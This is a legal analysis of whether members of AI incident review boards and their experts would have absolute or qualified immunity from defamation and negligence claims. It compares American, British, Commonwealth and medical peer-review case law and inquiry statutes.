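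The case came from a federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana. After a prisoner died in the prison hospital in 1975, two inmates, David Saxner and Alfred Cain, collected information about his death and passed it to the press and members of Congress. A committee of three prison officials found them guilty of encouraging a work stoppage. It took away time they had earned toward early release and ordered them separated from other inmates. The warden and then a regional director reversed the punishments and cleared the inmates' records. Saxner and Cain sued anyway, and a jury ordered each official to pay a total of $3,000.

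The committee's work resembled a judge's in some ways, because it heard evidence, assessed credibility and decided guilt. Blackmun nonetheless held that its members had only qualified immunity. They were prison officials temporarily away from their usual jobs, they worked alongside the officer who had brought the charge, and the warden they worked for reviewed their decisions. An inmate had no lawyer and no right to compel or cross-examine witnesses, and nobody kept a full transcript. The officials argued that prisoners were unusually likely to sue and that people of modest means might refuse to serve on the committee. The majority thought the officials were overstating the danger. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, would have given more weight to the hostility that prison officials face.

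Two of these points would count against an AI board. Neither a high risk of lawsuits nor an appeal system that had worked was enough to give the committee absolute immunity. The majority's objection to people judging their colleagues would also apply to a board like the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose outside members kept their jobs in the industry under review. Written safeguards may not solve the problem. In a later case (available from FindLaw), the federal appeals court for New York refused absolute immunity to Kihl, an official who conducted prison disciplinary hearings, although some trial judges had granted it because of protections in state rules.

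These cases concern constitutional claims, which a person criticized in a report would find hard to bring. Under *Paul v. Davis* (1976), damage to reputation alone does not support such a claim, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court nearly ruled out new kinds of constitutional damages claim against federal officials. Defamation is usually a matter of state law, and state courts set their own rules on who has absolute privilege, though many ask similar questions.

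### New York's requirement of a chance to answer

New York's highest court made one safeguard essential in a case brought by Jeanetta Stega, a medical scientist who chaired the board that oversaw clinical trials at a Manhattan hospital. The hospital fired her in 2012 after accusing her of a conflict of interest and of improperly taking money from a trial's sponsor. She complained to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sent inspectors. Stephen Friedman, the hospital's acting chief medical officer, told an inspector that Stega had "channeled" the sponsor's funds to a group at her home address, and the inspection report repeated this. Stega sued Friedman and the hospital, but not the inspectors.

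In *Stega v. New York Downtown Hospital*, an intermediate appeals court dismissed Stega's defamation claim because FDA procedures allowed for an adversarial hearing and court review. The state's highest court reversed by four votes to two. Fahey (2018) explained that absolute privilege applies in such proceedings only if the person defamed can contest what others say about them. If the FDA had moved to disqualify the hospital's board, the board could have asked for a hearing, but Stega had no right to attend, or even to know about the report. Friedman therefore had at most a qualified privilege.

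The court relied on *Toker v. Pollak* (1978), in which it had refused absolute privilege for accusations made to New York City's Department of Investigation. The department held no hearing and could not grant any remedy that a court might review. Fahey contrasts *Toker* with *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), where the privilege protected an employer's report to a securities regulator about a departing broker. The broker could defend himself before a hearing panel and ask arbitrators to remove the statement.

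Judge Rivera objected in dissent that the majority had made a speaker's protection depend on whom the speaker criticized, so someone answering an inspector's questions would have absolute privilege for one sentence and not for the next. This is a serious problem for witnesses, who do not choose an agency's procedures. It is a much smaller problem for members of a review body, who can often arrange a hearing for everyone they intend to criticize. If they give a hearing only to the developer, they might have absolute privilege against the developer but not against the manager, even though both are suing over the same report. A hearing alone might not be enough, because the court in *Toker* also counted the investigators' lack of power against absolute privilege.

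Even members of a minor local body can qualify for absolute immunity. In *Corvetti v. Town of Lake Pleasant* (2017), as summarized by the New York Appellate Digest, a state appeals court granted it to the individual members of a town board that reviews property tax assessments. The board's decisions were quasi-judicial, and owners who disagreed could challenge them in court. A national board that investigates serious AI incidents could lack these features even if its members were far better qualified.

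### The Commonwealth test

In *Royal Aquarium v. Parkinson* (1892), the English Court of Appeal held that a duty to act fairly does not by itself give a body's members absolute privilege. The Royal Aquarium, a place of entertainment in Westminster, needed a music and dancing license from London County Council. At the licensing meeting, a councillor named Parkinson described one of its performances as indecent, and the Aquarium's owners sued him for slander. Lord Esher confined absolute privilege to courts and to tribunals with similar attributes. Lord Justice Lopes said that "judicial" can describe either the work of a court or administrative work that officials must do with a fair and open mind. The council's licensing was judicial only in the second sense, so Parkinson had only a qualified privilege. He lost that too, because the jury had found malice in the form of an unreasoning prejudice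 against such entertainments.

The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Canada, considered a body much more like an AI review board in *O'Connor v. Waldron* (1935). Waldron, a barrister, sued O'Connor for slander over remarks O'Connor made as a commissioner investigating an alleged price-fixing combine under a Canadian statute. O'Connor could summon witnesses and require them to give evidence, as a court can. Lord Atkin nevertheless held that O'Connor had no absolute privilege, because his work ended in a report that did not determine anyone's rights or guilt. The power to issue subpoenas, which several of the proposed American boards would have, is therefore not enough to give an investigator absolute privilege.

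The House of Lords was more generous to another reporting body in *Trapp v. Mackie* (1979), holding that a witness at a local inquiry had absolute privilege. The Secretary of State for Scotland had ordered the inquiry into whether a Scottish education authority was justified in dismissing a headmaster, Dr. Trapp. Trapp later sued the witness, who chaired the education committee, alleging that he had knowingly lied to the inquiry. Lord Diplock said that a court should consider the legal authority under which a body acts, the nature of the question it must answer, its procedure and the legal consequences of its conclusion. No single feature of a court is indispensable. This inquiry had a statutory basis, examined a specific dispute and heard sworn witnesses in public, and lawyers for each side could cross-examine them. The minister did not have to accept the inquiry's report, but it was likely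 to have a major influence on his decision about Trapp's dismissal.

Under *Trapp*, therefore, an investigating board that makes no final decisions might still have absolute privilege. A board would have a fair argument for it in a British court if a statute required a regulator to consider the board's report before deciding whether to suspend a developer's license, and if the board examined witnesses in public hearings at which the developer had lawyers. A board that interviewed engineers in private and published lessons for the industry would be much closer to the inquiry in *O'Connor*.

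### A hired competitor and a school board

Courts can also protect a person who works for a tribunal without sitting on it. Mark Reenstierna and Kenneth Currier were New England's two leading appraisers of gas stations and convenience stores. In 2011 someone complained anonymously to New Hampshire's appraisal board that Reenstierna had appraised a property while his license was expired. The official handling the complaint had no experience with such properties, so the board asked Currier to review the appraisal. His report went beyond the license problem and listed six flaws in his competitor's work. The board reprimanded Reenstierna, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a course and tell his clients, but in 2013 it reconsidered and dismissed the whole complaint.

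Reenstierna sued Currier for defamation and interference with his business, alleging that Currier had deliberately written a false report and falsely certified that he was unbiased. In *Reenstierna v. Currier* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire dismissed these claims without deciding whether the accusations were true. Under New Hampshire law, absolute witness immunity covers statements made before a hearing begins if someone is seriously considering one in good faith. The judge applied this immunity to Currier's report and even to his decision to accept the job.

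A divided appeals court agreed that the report was protected. In *Reenstierna v. Currier*, Lipez (2017) noted that the investigation could lead to a disciplinary hearing under the board's rules, so a hearing was under serious consideration when Currier wrote the report. But Lipez corrected the trial judge, explaining that New Hampshire's rule stops the other side from using protected statements to establish liability and does not give a witness blanket immunity from suit. If an AI investigator also mishandles model weights or leaks a file, such a rule might not block a claim based on that conduct, since the claim might not rely on the report.

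Judge Barron, dissenting, would have asked the New Hampshire Supreme Court to settle the question. Currier was helping the state decide whether it had a case to bring, which is more a detective's job than a witness's. Barron worried that, under the majority's reasoning, police officers could claim absolute immunity for their investigations merely because they might testify later. New Hampshire gives even prosecutors only qualified immunity when they investigate. The dissent is more persuasive on policy, but the majority was applying a state precedent and had little freedom to change it.

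An outside expert hired by an AI board would benefit from the ruling only if the board could hold a hearing or its report might realistically lead to one elsewhere. A board whose process ends with a published report could not offer its expert this protection. The case also shows a drawback of absolute protection, because no court ever decided whether Currier had used a public assignment to damage his main rival. A developer would have the same suspicion about a board member from a competing lab.

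A Virginia case from October 2025 shows that a member's absolute immunity can cover only part of a document. Judith Brooks-Buck, a member of the Suffolk school board, began disciplinary proceedings against another member. Her written account of the alleged misconduct also accused Deborah Wahlstrom, a private citizen and frequent critic of the board, of perjury in an earlier lawsuit. Tyron Riddick, another board member, attached the account to an official notice. According to *Legislative Immunity Only Protects Legislative Acts*, a lawyer's summary of the ruling, Wahlstrom had won the earlier lawsuit, a freedom of information case she brought against the board. She sued both members for defamation.

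The members relied on legislative immunity, which protects lawmakers, including members of local boards, and is separate from judicial immunity. In *Brooks-Buck v. Wahlstrom*, Chafin (2025) held for the Virginia Supreme Court that their immunity claims did not justify dismissing the case. Disciplining a fellow member is a legislative act, so the immunity could cover what they wrote about that member. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Tort* (2025) reports that it might not cover what they wrote about Wahlstrom, which a reasonable judge could regard as "gratuitous and nonessential" to the proceedings. Their other defenses also failed at this stage, because they had no sovereign immunity when sued personally for an intentional wrong, and Virginia's statutory protection for public statements does not apply to knowing or reckless falsehoods. Sands Anderson's *The Supreme Court of Virginia Clarifies the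 Scope of Legislative Immunity* (2025) explains that the result is provisional because the court had to assume that Wahlstrom's allegations were true and sent the case back for fact-finding.

Judicial privilege has a comparable limit. Under the New York rule that Fahey describes, a statement in court is privileged only if it is material and pertinent to the questions involved. A report on how an AI agent escaped its test environment can name the manager who missed the alert if that helps explain the escape. A paragraph about the manager's conduct at a previous company might not be protected, even if the rest of the report is.

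### Advisory, investigating and penalty boards

The table applies the *Cleavinger* factors to typical boards of each type. The third column assumes that the board gives the accused a formal hearing before it imposes a penalty.

| Factor | Advisory board | Investigating board | Board that can impose penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of harassing lawsuits | Low, since it rarely blames anyone | High | High |
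| Safeguards for the person blamed | Few | Perhaps a chance to comment on a draft | Notice, evidence and written reasons |
| Insulation from politics | Often weak | Better if members have fixed terms | Strong if only serious misconduct justifies removal |
| Role of precedent | None | Small, since each report explains one event | Earlier decisions guide later ones |
| Adversary process | None | Usually none | Each side can challenge the other's evidence |
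| Correction of errors on appeal | None | Usually none | Appeal within the agency or to a court |
| Likely protection without a statute | Qualified | Qualified | Absolute for the decision itself |

An advisory board, such as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in Senator Warner's bill, has almost nothing in common with a court and none of the procedures that might justify absolute privilege. This matters mainly if its members illustrate a recommendation with a named company's mistakes, because they would be making damaging statements.

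The investigating boards have a greater need for absolute immunity but only a slightly better claim to it. Members of the board in Senator Markey's bill would have five-year terms and Senate confirmation, making them much more independent than the Terre Haute committee. But the bill gives them no power to decide anything, so their findings would have no legal effect for a court to correct. A judge following *O'Connor* would probably treat them as investigators, and a judge following *Stega* would ask whether the manager had a hearing. The House bill's board would vote on whether to open a review. That vote looks like the decision to start proceedings that *Butz* protects, but immunity in *Butz* depended on the target's right to contest the case before an impartial decision-maker.

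Such a board could try to earn absolute immunity by behaving more like a court. It could hold adversarial hearings, let the developer's lawyers cross-examine engineers and issue formal rulings. This would make investigations slower and more expensive, and engineers would probably be less frank about their mistakes. The board would still lack the power to decide anything, so it might accept these drawbacks and get only qualified protection. It would be much simpler to grant the immunity in the statute that creates the board. Courts can also disagree about whether similar bodies are immune, and people deciding whether to join a board need to know that they will be protected before they publish.

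An immunity clause matters most for outside experts, who may not count as federal employees. The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers most panels of outsiders that advise federal agencies. It regulates their membership, meetings and records but does not give members general immunity.

A board with power to fine a developer, or to ban a manager from safety work, could more confidently expect courts to give its members absolute immunity. In *Bettencourt v. Board of Registration in Medicine* (1990), a federal appeals court held that members of the Massachusetts medical board had absolute immunity from a damages claim over their decision to revoke a doctor's license, because they had done a judge's job under rules that let the doctor defend himself and appeal. Courts sometimes extend similar immunity to arbitrators and private regulators who do comparable work.

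Even then, the protection would depend on what the members were doing. They act as judges when they vote to fine the developer after a hearing, as investigators when they interview witnesses beforehand, and as neither when they later describe the manager as reckless on television. Having separate staff investigate, as federal agencies must when hearing examiners decide formal cases, would make the members' claim to immunity easier to defend.

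### Inquiry statutes

Britain has dealt with the problem by statute. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a minister can set up an inquiry into events that have caused, or could cause, public concern, which could include a serious AI incident. Section 2 prevents the panel from ruling on civil or criminal liability. The government's notes on that section, reproduced in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Explanatory notes*, say that inquiries "are not courts" and that their findings have no legal effect. Parliament gave inquiries a court's protection even though, under *O'Connor*, these limits would count heavily against absolute privilege.

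Section 37, *Immunity from suit* (2005), has separate rules for lawsuits in general and for defamation. The general rule is that "no action lies" against a panel member for acts or omissions "in the execution of his duty". This covers negligence, defamation and other civil claims. Good faith is required only if the member acted in "purported execution" of the duty, meaning outside the role while claiming to act within it. The same immunity covers the inquiry's lawyers, its expert assessors and anyone else engaged to help it.

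The defamation rule protects statements rather than people. Anything a person says or writes "in or for the purposes of proceedings" before the inquiry, including its reports, has the same privilege as in court proceedings. A panel's false finding about the manager would therefore have absolute privilege even if one member had written it out of malice. The manager could not avoid this by arguing that the malicious member was no longer doing their duty, though that argument might have had some chance if members had only the general immunity.

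If a panel member carelessly lost model weights while examining them for the inquiry, the general immunity would probably protect the member from the developer's negligence claim, because handling evidence is part of the job. A member who sold a draft to a newspaper would be harder to defend, because the leak would not be part of the member's duty or an honest attempt to carry it out, and it would not serve the inquiry's proceedings. The general immunity also applies only during the inquiry, and not while a minister has suspended the inquiry, so a member who gives interviews after the inquiry ends must rely on ordinary defenses.

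Before the 2005 act, government departments usually had to promise to indemnify inquiries. The explanatory notes on *Section 37* (2005) say that arranging this could cause delays at the start of an inquiry, and that a royal commission had criticized the lack of statutory protection as early as 1966. Northern Ireland used the same model in a 2013 act for a single inquiry, into the historical abuse of children in institutions. The notes on *Section 18* of that act list the inquiry's staff among the people the section protects.

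Australian law gives similar protection in fewer words. Section 7 of the Royal Commissions Act 1902 gives a commissioner, in the exercise of their duty, "the same protection and immunity as a Justice of the High Court". Catherine Holmes had this protection when her 2023 report on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, criticized former ministers and senior officials by name. To understand the provision, a reader has to know how far a judge's immunity goes. It applies only to royal commissions, so it does not protect members of Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board.

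The Supreme Court of Canada considered a clause of this type in *Morier v. Rivard* (1985). Rivard sued members of Quebec's police commission over an inquiry, claiming they had exceeded their powers and not given him a proper chance to answer the allegations against him. Quebec law gave them the same protection as Superior Court judges. The court held that this protection was absolute and ended the suit without a trial, because even a serious procedural error would not remove a judge's immunity. A legislature could therefore fully protect a commissioner like O'Connor without giving him any more power to decide people's rights than he had in 1935. Rivard's complaint about procedure belonged in an application for judicial review, in which a court can examine an inquiry's conduct without making its members pay damages.

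*Morier* also shows a weakness in relying on statutory immunity alone. Under *Stega*, members of a review body may lose their absolute privilege if they do not let people answer accusations, which gives them a reason to do so. A clause giving members the same immunity as judges removes that incentive, so the legislature must impose the duty separately. British rules do this by requiring a statutory inquiry to send a warning letter to anyone its report will significantly criticize and give them a reasonable opportunity to respond.

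New Zealand gives inquiry members weaker protection than Britain does. Its Inquiries Act 2013 protects them for what they do, say and report in using their powers, unless they act in bad faith. Members who honestly but mistakenly blamed the manager would be as safe from damages as their British counterparts. The manager would be in a better position than in Britain if a member had knowingly included a false accusation, but a manager who only suspected this could also put an honest member through at least the early stages of a lawsuit.

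### British inquiries without a statute

Ministers can also set up an inquiry outside the 2005 Act by asking a retired judge or a group of experts to investigate and report without statutory powers. A government that wanted quick answers about an AI incident might well do so. The law firm Blake Morgan's *Public inquiries, Freedom of Information Act 2000 and defamation* notes that these inquiries tend to finish much sooner because they do not have to follow the Act and its procedural rules. However, they cannot compel anyone to attend or to give evidence under oath, and if a developer refused to hand over its logs, the panel could only criticise the refusal publicly.

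The panel's members would not have the immunity or the defamation privilege in section 37. They could ask a court to recognize absolute privilege under *Trapp*, but they would start from a weak position because their inquiry would have no basis in legislation and their report would have no legal consequences. They would more likely have to rely on qualified privilege, the public-interest defense and any indemnity the department had agreed to give them. Witnesses would have the same difficulty. An engineer who accused the manager before a statutory inquiry would have absolute privilege, but would normally have only qualified privilege for saying the same thing to an informal panel.

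Parliament can close part of this gap by ordering a review body's report to be published. Under the Parliamentary Papers Act 1840, a court must stop a case brought over a document that either House has ordered to be published. The Iraq Inquiry had no statutory powers, but its 2016 report gained this protection because the House of Commons ordered it to be printed. Such an order protects only the publication of the report, and does not cover an earlier leak, an unguarded remark at a press conference or a claim that the panel mishandled a developer's secrets.

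A minister can also convert an informal inquiry into a statutory one. The government did this in 2021 with the Post Office Horizon inquiry, which was examining faulty accounting software that had led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran post office branches. Conversion gives the chair power to compel evidence and protects the members under section 37 from then on. It probably does not protect what they said or did earlier, because section 37 applies to acts during an inquiry under the Act. Members of an AI panel who expect resistance from a developer would do better to ask for statutory status before they begin.

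## Protection that depends on good faith

Members who have no absolute immunity usually have qualified protection. Lawyers also call it "good-faith" protection, but both terms cover several different rules. Some depend on what the member actually believed, so they protect a careless member but not a dishonest one. Others depend on what a reasonable person would have done, and a court applying them may ignore the member's motives. The choice of rule affects both the cost and the result of a lawsuit.

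### Malice in English law

The English rule on qualified privilege comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Horrocks v Lowe* (1974). Robert Horrocks, a Conservative councillor in Bolton, controlled a property company that had sold the town council a plot of land under a covenant against building on it. The council overlooked the covenant and leased the plot to a Conservative club, which had almost finished its clubhouse when the mistake was discovered. Horrocks's company was reluctant to release the covenant because people who had bought neighboring land from it expected the plot to stay empty, and the council had to compensate the club. Peter Lowe, a Labour alderman who wanted Horrocks removed from the finance committee, attacked him over the affair at a council meeting in November 1969, and Horrocks sued for slander.

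The trial judge accepted that Lowe believed everything he had said, but awarded Horrocks £400 because he thought the speech showed "gross and unreasoning prejudice" and that this amounted to malice. The Court of Appeal overturned the award, and the House of Lords agreed. Lowe kept the privilege despite his prejudice because he believed what he said and had not misused the occasion.

A review body member who claims this privilege must show that the occasion qualified for it. Typically, the member needs a duty to make the statement or an interest in making it, and the audience needs a matching interest in receiving it. A council meeting easily qualifies, but a report on a public website may not, since most of its readers have no special interest in it. The member's position is stronger if legislation requires the body to publish. Once the member has shown that the occasion was privileged, the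 safety manager has to prove malice.

The manager can do this by proving that the member did not believe the finding. Such proof is usually conclusive, as the House of Lords repeated in *Fraser v Mirza* (1993), though some people have a duty to pass on accusations they do not believe. Recklessness has the same effect. In a passage from *Horrocks* reproduced by Alexi, a legal research service, Lord Diplock equates publishing without caring about the truth with knowing that a statement is false. He does not extend this to "carelessness, impulsiveness or irrationality" in arriving at a belief. In the Royal Aquarium case, Lord Esher thought that Parkinson's prejudice might have made him reckless about the truth. Lowe, in *Horrocks*, was also prejudiced but was convinced that he was right.

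A member who believed the finding can still lose the privilege by publishing it mainly for an improper reason, though claimants rarely succeed on motive alone. Lord Diplock's examples, restated by the Court of Appeal in *Greenstein v CAA* (2021), include venting personal spite, seeking a private advantage and adding irrelevant accusations. Disliking the manager is not enough. In another passage on Alexi, Lord Diplock says that malice of this kind exists only if the wish to do one's duty "plays no significant part" in the decision to publish. A member who was glad to expose the manager would therefore keep the privilege, but one who wrote the finding to win customers for an employer could lose it.

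Courts judge each member's good faith separately. In *Egger v Viscount Chelmsford* (1965), the Court of Appeal held that honest members of a Kennel Club committee kept their privilege even though some colleagues had acted maliciously.

English judges can reject a weak allegation of malice before trial. Tony Greenstein, a political activist, sued a charity, the Campaign Against Antisemitism, over articles that mentioned his decades-old convictions, including one for stealing and using a credit card. The case concerned the defense of truth rather than privilege, but malice was decisive because a publisher cannot rely on the truth of an old, "spent" conviction that it publishes maliciously. Greenstein alleged that the charity wanted to smear him. The Court of Appeal held that a claimant must set out specific facts that are more consistent with malice than with its absence, and that Greenstein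 had offered little more than assertion.

The manager would have to meet this standard before seeing the members' internal emails, since each side normally discloses its documents only after setting out its case. This helps honest members, but it also helps a malicious member who has left no evidence of malice. The standard does not always end a case quickly. The articles about Greenstein dated from 2017 and early 2018, and he lost his appeal in July 2021.

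### Immunity with an exception for bad faith

Legislatures often grant an immunity that covers negligence claims as well as defamation, with an exception for bad faith. Schedule 1ZA of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* has a typical example for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator. The FCA, its members and its staff are not liable in damages for anything they do or fail to do "in the discharge, or purported discharge" of its functions. The word "purported" can help someone who honestly but wrongly thinks that the FCA has a particular power. Because the clause covers the FCA as well as individuals, a claimant cannot avoid it by suing the FCA instead.

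Members need only show that they were doing the FCA's work. The claimant must then prove bad faith, which the clause does not define. In *Melton Medes v Securities and Investments Board* (1995), a judge interpreting an earlier regulator's immunity took bad faith to mean either malice (personal spite or a desire to injure for improper reasons) or knowing that one had no power to make the decision. A similar clause for an AI board would protect a member who carelessly published a false finding or left model weights on an unsecured laptop, but not one who set out to frame the manager.

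The FCA clause has a second exception, for damages under the Human Rights Act 1998 when a public authority violates someone's rights. The right to respect for private life can cover reputation, so if a board with the same clause carelessly ruined the manager's reputation, the manager might win damages even though everyone on the board had acted honestly. British courts award such damages sparingly, and the amounts are usually modest.

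Defendants can fare much worse if a judge lets an allegation of bad faith go to trial. The Bank of England had an immunity like the FCA's when BCCI, a bank it supervised, collapsed in 1991 after a huge fraud. BCCI's liquidators and depositors sued in 1993, and to get past the immunity they had to accuse the Bank's officials of dishonesty, not just poor supervision. In *Three Rivers v Bank of England* (2001), the House of Lords allowed the case to go to trial by three votes to two. The trial began in 2004, and the liquidators dropped the case in November 2005, after more than 250 days in court. The Bank had spent tens of millions of pounds on its defense, much of which it recovered. Unlike an institution, a part-time board member could not afford such a case without an indemnity.

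### American immunity from constitutional claims

American officials sued for violating the Constitution once had a good-faith defense that depended partly on their intentions, so an official who acted maliciously could lose it even if the law was unclear. The US Supreme Court removed this part of the test in *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982). Ernest Fitzgerald, who had lost his job with the Air Force, accused two aides to President Nixon, Bryce Harlow and Alexander Butterfield, of conspiring to get rid of him. Butterfield had circulated a memo reporting that Fitzgerald planned to "blow the whistle" on "shoddy purchasing practices". Butterfield argued that nearly eight years of discovery had produced no evidence that he had caused Fitzgerald any injury. The court noted that some judges treated good faith as a question only a jury could answer, and that investigating it could mean questioning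 many of an official's colleagues.

Since *Harlow*, officials who exercise discretion have been immune from damages unless they violate a clearly established constitutional or statutory right that a reasonable person would have known about. The official has to raise the defense, and in most federal courts the claimant must then show that the law was already clear. A judge can often decide whether the defense applies without examining the official's intentions, and the court said discovery should wait until then. If the judge rejects the defense on a point of law, the official can normally appeal without waiting for a trial.

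This test protects officials from liability for most mistakes. According to LSU Law Center's *The Clearly Established Rights Test*, the defense is unavailable only to officials who are plainly incompetent or knowingly violate the law. Motive still matters if it is part of the violation, as when an official punishes someone for criticizing the government. Justice Brennan pointed out in *Harlow* that claimants may sometimes need discovery to learn what an official knew.

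The immunity does not cover defamation claims under state law, so it matters more when a public board gathers evidence than when it publishes. For example, if a state board ordered an engineer to hand over a personal phone, the engineer might sue its members over an unconstitutional search.

An outside expert faced a claim of this kind in Rialto, California. Nicholas Delia, a firefighter, missed three weeks of work after falling ill at a toxic spill, and private investigators saw him buying rolls of insulation. The city suspected he was working on his house and hired Steve Filarsky, a private employment lawyer, to question him. Filarsky ordered Delia to produce the insulation to show he had not used it, even though Delia's lawyer repeatedly threatened to sue Filarsky personally. An appeals court held that the order violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. It gave the city's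 officials immunity because the law had not been clear, but denied it to Filarsky because he was not a city employee.

In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that refusal. Chief Justice Roberts explained that 19th-century governments relied heavily on part-time and temporary workers, whom the common law protected in the same way as permanent officials. He added that experts, who can choose other work, might turn down public assignments if they alone could be liable for something they had done alongside immune officials. He also worried that nobody could predict how courts would classify people who did a lot of work for a city without being on its staff, and wrote that "an uncertain immunity is little better than no immunity at all."

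In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), however, the US Supreme Court had denied immunity, by five votes to four, to prison guards in Tennessee who worked for a large company that ran the prison for profit with limited state supervision. The majority thought that competition gave the company reason to keep its guards from being too aggressive or too timid. The company also had to carry insurance, and it could offer higher pay to make up for the risk of lawsuits. The ruling did not decide whether immunity covers a private individual who works briefly with a government body or under close official supervision, as Filarsky later did.

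An academic who joined a state AI board for one investigation would probably be treated like Filarsky, while a company with a long contract to run all of a state's AI investigations would look more like the prison operator. Many arrangements would fall in between. Sotomayor (2012) cautioned in *Filarsky v. Delia* that not every private individual who works for the government necessarily qualifies for immunity.

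### Medical peer review

Doctors on hospital committees review their colleagues' work and can recommend restricting what a colleague may do. In the US Code's *Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986*, Congress found that the threat of damages, including triple damages under antitrust law, unreasonably discouraged doctors from taking part. Congress was also concerned that peer review could be abused, and LSU Law Center's *The Federal Peer Review Law* notes that the Patrick case was in the news at the time. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, had persuaded a jury that doctors at a competing clinic had used peer review against him to reduce competition.

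The act protects the reviewing body, its members and staff, its contractors and anyone who assists it. The US Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title sets out four conditions for this protection:

1. The reviewers acted in the reasonable belief that they were furthering quality health care.
2. They made a reasonable effort to obtain the facts.
3. They gave the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or used other procedures that were fair in the circumstances.
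4. They reasonably believed that the facts they had found warranted the action.

Courts presume that the reviewers met all four conditions unless the doctor shows that they probably failed to meet at least one.

A hearing is certain to count as adequate if the hospital follows the procedures listed in the act. These include at least 30 days' notice, a right to bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, a written decision, and a panel with no direct competitors of the doctor. A hearing that departs from the list can still be adequate. The hospital can restrict a doctor for up to 14 days without a hearing while it investigates, or act immediately against an imminent danger and hold the hearing later.

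Federal appeals courts treat the conditions as objective, so a doctor cannot defeat the protection just by proving that the reviewers acted in bad faith. This is the main difference from the English rule in *Horrocks*. The American act gives more protection than the English rule to a spiteful reviewer who has good evidence, but less to an honest reviewer who barely investigated.

The act bars damages but not lawsuits, and LSU Law Center's *Protection from Liability* lists civil rights claims and actions by the federal government or a state attorney general among the act's exceptions. The act covers only decisions that affect a doctor's hospital privileges or membership of a professional society, so Congress would have to adapt it to cover a board that only publishes findings.

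### *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems*

The dispute that the Fifth Circuit decided in *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems* (2008) showed the limits of this protection. On May 12, 1998, Lawrence Poliner, a cardiologist at Presbyterian Hospital of Dallas, treated a patient who was having a heart attack. He opened a partly blocked artery but missed another that was completely blocked, and the patient later went into shock from internal bleeding. Reviewers had already questioned Poliner's judgment in several other cases. James Knochel, who chaired the internal medicine department, asked him to stop performing cardiac catheterizations while colleagues investigated, or be suspended. Knochel refused to give him more time to consult a lawyer, and Poliner agreed in writing on May 14.

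Six cardiologists then reviewed 44 of Poliner's cases and concluded that he had given substandard care in more than half. The hospital extended the restriction, gave him a chance to respond at a meeting on June 11, and suspended some of his privileges the next day. In November a hearing committee found that the evidence available in June had justified the suspension, but recommended that he return to work with a condition. The suspension had lasted about five months.

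Poliner sued in May 2000, claiming that his solo practice had threatened the hospital's dominant cardiology groups. In September 2003 the trial judge ruled that the June suspension met the act's conditions, and dismissed the claims against doctors who had only served on the reviewing committees. But he let the claims against Knochel, two other doctors and the hospital over the temporary restrictions in May and June proceed, because Poliner might have agreed to those restrictions only under threat.

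At the trial in 2004, the jury did not hear what the six cardiologists had concluded. It awarded Poliner about $366 million across all his claims, although he presented evidence of only about $10,000 in lost income. The two other doctors settled. Poliner chose to recover for defamation, and the judge reduced the damages to $22.5 million. Interest brought the judgment to about $33 million.

The Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment in July 2008 and awarded Poliner nothing. The judges considered what Knochel and his colleagues knew when they acted, not whether later experts agreed with them. The judges seriously doubted that anyone had acted to suppress competition, but held that motive was irrelevant. A breach of the hospital's own bylaws would not matter either if the hospital had met the federal conditions. The judges accepted that the act could produce harsh results, but said that a doctor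 facing an abusive review could still ask a court to order a stop to it. CCBJ's *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The law favored the reviewers throughout, yet even the committee members whom the judge dismissed had waited more than three years, and Knochel waited more than eight. Part of the problem was the lack of an early appeal. In *Decker v. IHC Hospitals* (1992), another federal appeals court held that defendants relying on the 1986 act cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge refuses them immunity, because the act protects them from damages, not from being sued. An official relying on *Harlow* normally can appeal immediately. The lack of an early appeal also mattered in a Florida case that predates Poliner's and is included in UNLV's *Medical Staff Boycotts*. The hospital in that case had to appeal against a $4.2 million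 judgment to get the act's protection.

The act also doesn't guarantee that successful defendants will recover their legal fees. The doctor who sued has to pay them only if the claim, or the doctor's conduct of the case, was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. A claim that a jury had accepted would be hard to call frivolous, even if the verdict was later overturned.

### Evidence on whether the 1986 act worked

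If fear of lawsuits had been the main thing holding reviewers back, hospitals should have disciplined more doctors once the act protected the reviewers. This is difficult to test because the act has applied throughout the country since 1989, leaving no states without it for comparison. Hospitals must report serious restrictions on doctors to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which the act created, and these reports are the best available measure of discipline.

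The reports do not suggest that peer review flourished. *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, found widespread under-reporting, which the group thought raised serious questions about peer review itself. Many states add their own protections for reviewers, but a comparison of state laws found that only a strong penalty for failing to report affected how much hospitals reported.

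This evidence is limited because a hospital can discipline a doctor without reporting it, and the number of reports is a poor measure of whether reviewers reached the right conclusions. Still, the evidence suggests that legal protection alone probably doesn't produce candid reviews. Committee members may hesitate to damage a colleague's career even if nobody can sue them, and a hospital may prefer to avoid publicity. An AI board drawn from a small industry could have the same difficulty unless its statute also required it to publish.

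### The four rules compared

The table assumes that a member has met the basic requirements of each rule. The last row shows how the 1986 act's conditions would work if Congress adapted them for an AI board.

| Rule | Careless error | Known falsehood | Hidden conflict of interest | Cost of defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English qualified privilege | Member keeps protection from defamation claims if the belief was honest | Member almost always loses protection | Member keeps protection unless the conflict supplied the dominant motive | Moderate if a judge rejects the malice allegation early; high if it goes to trial |
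| Immunity except for bad faith (FCA clause) | Member keeps protection, including from negligence claims, but not from human rights damages | Member probably loses protection | Member keeps protection unless the conflict led to bad faith | Potentially very high if a judge allows a trial about dishonesty |
| US qualified immunity | Member keeps protection unless the error violated a clearly established right | No protection from defamation claims; for constitutional claims, depends on whether the lie violated a clearly established right | Usually irrelevant unless motive is part of the violation | Often lower, because discovery normally waits and the member can appeal early |
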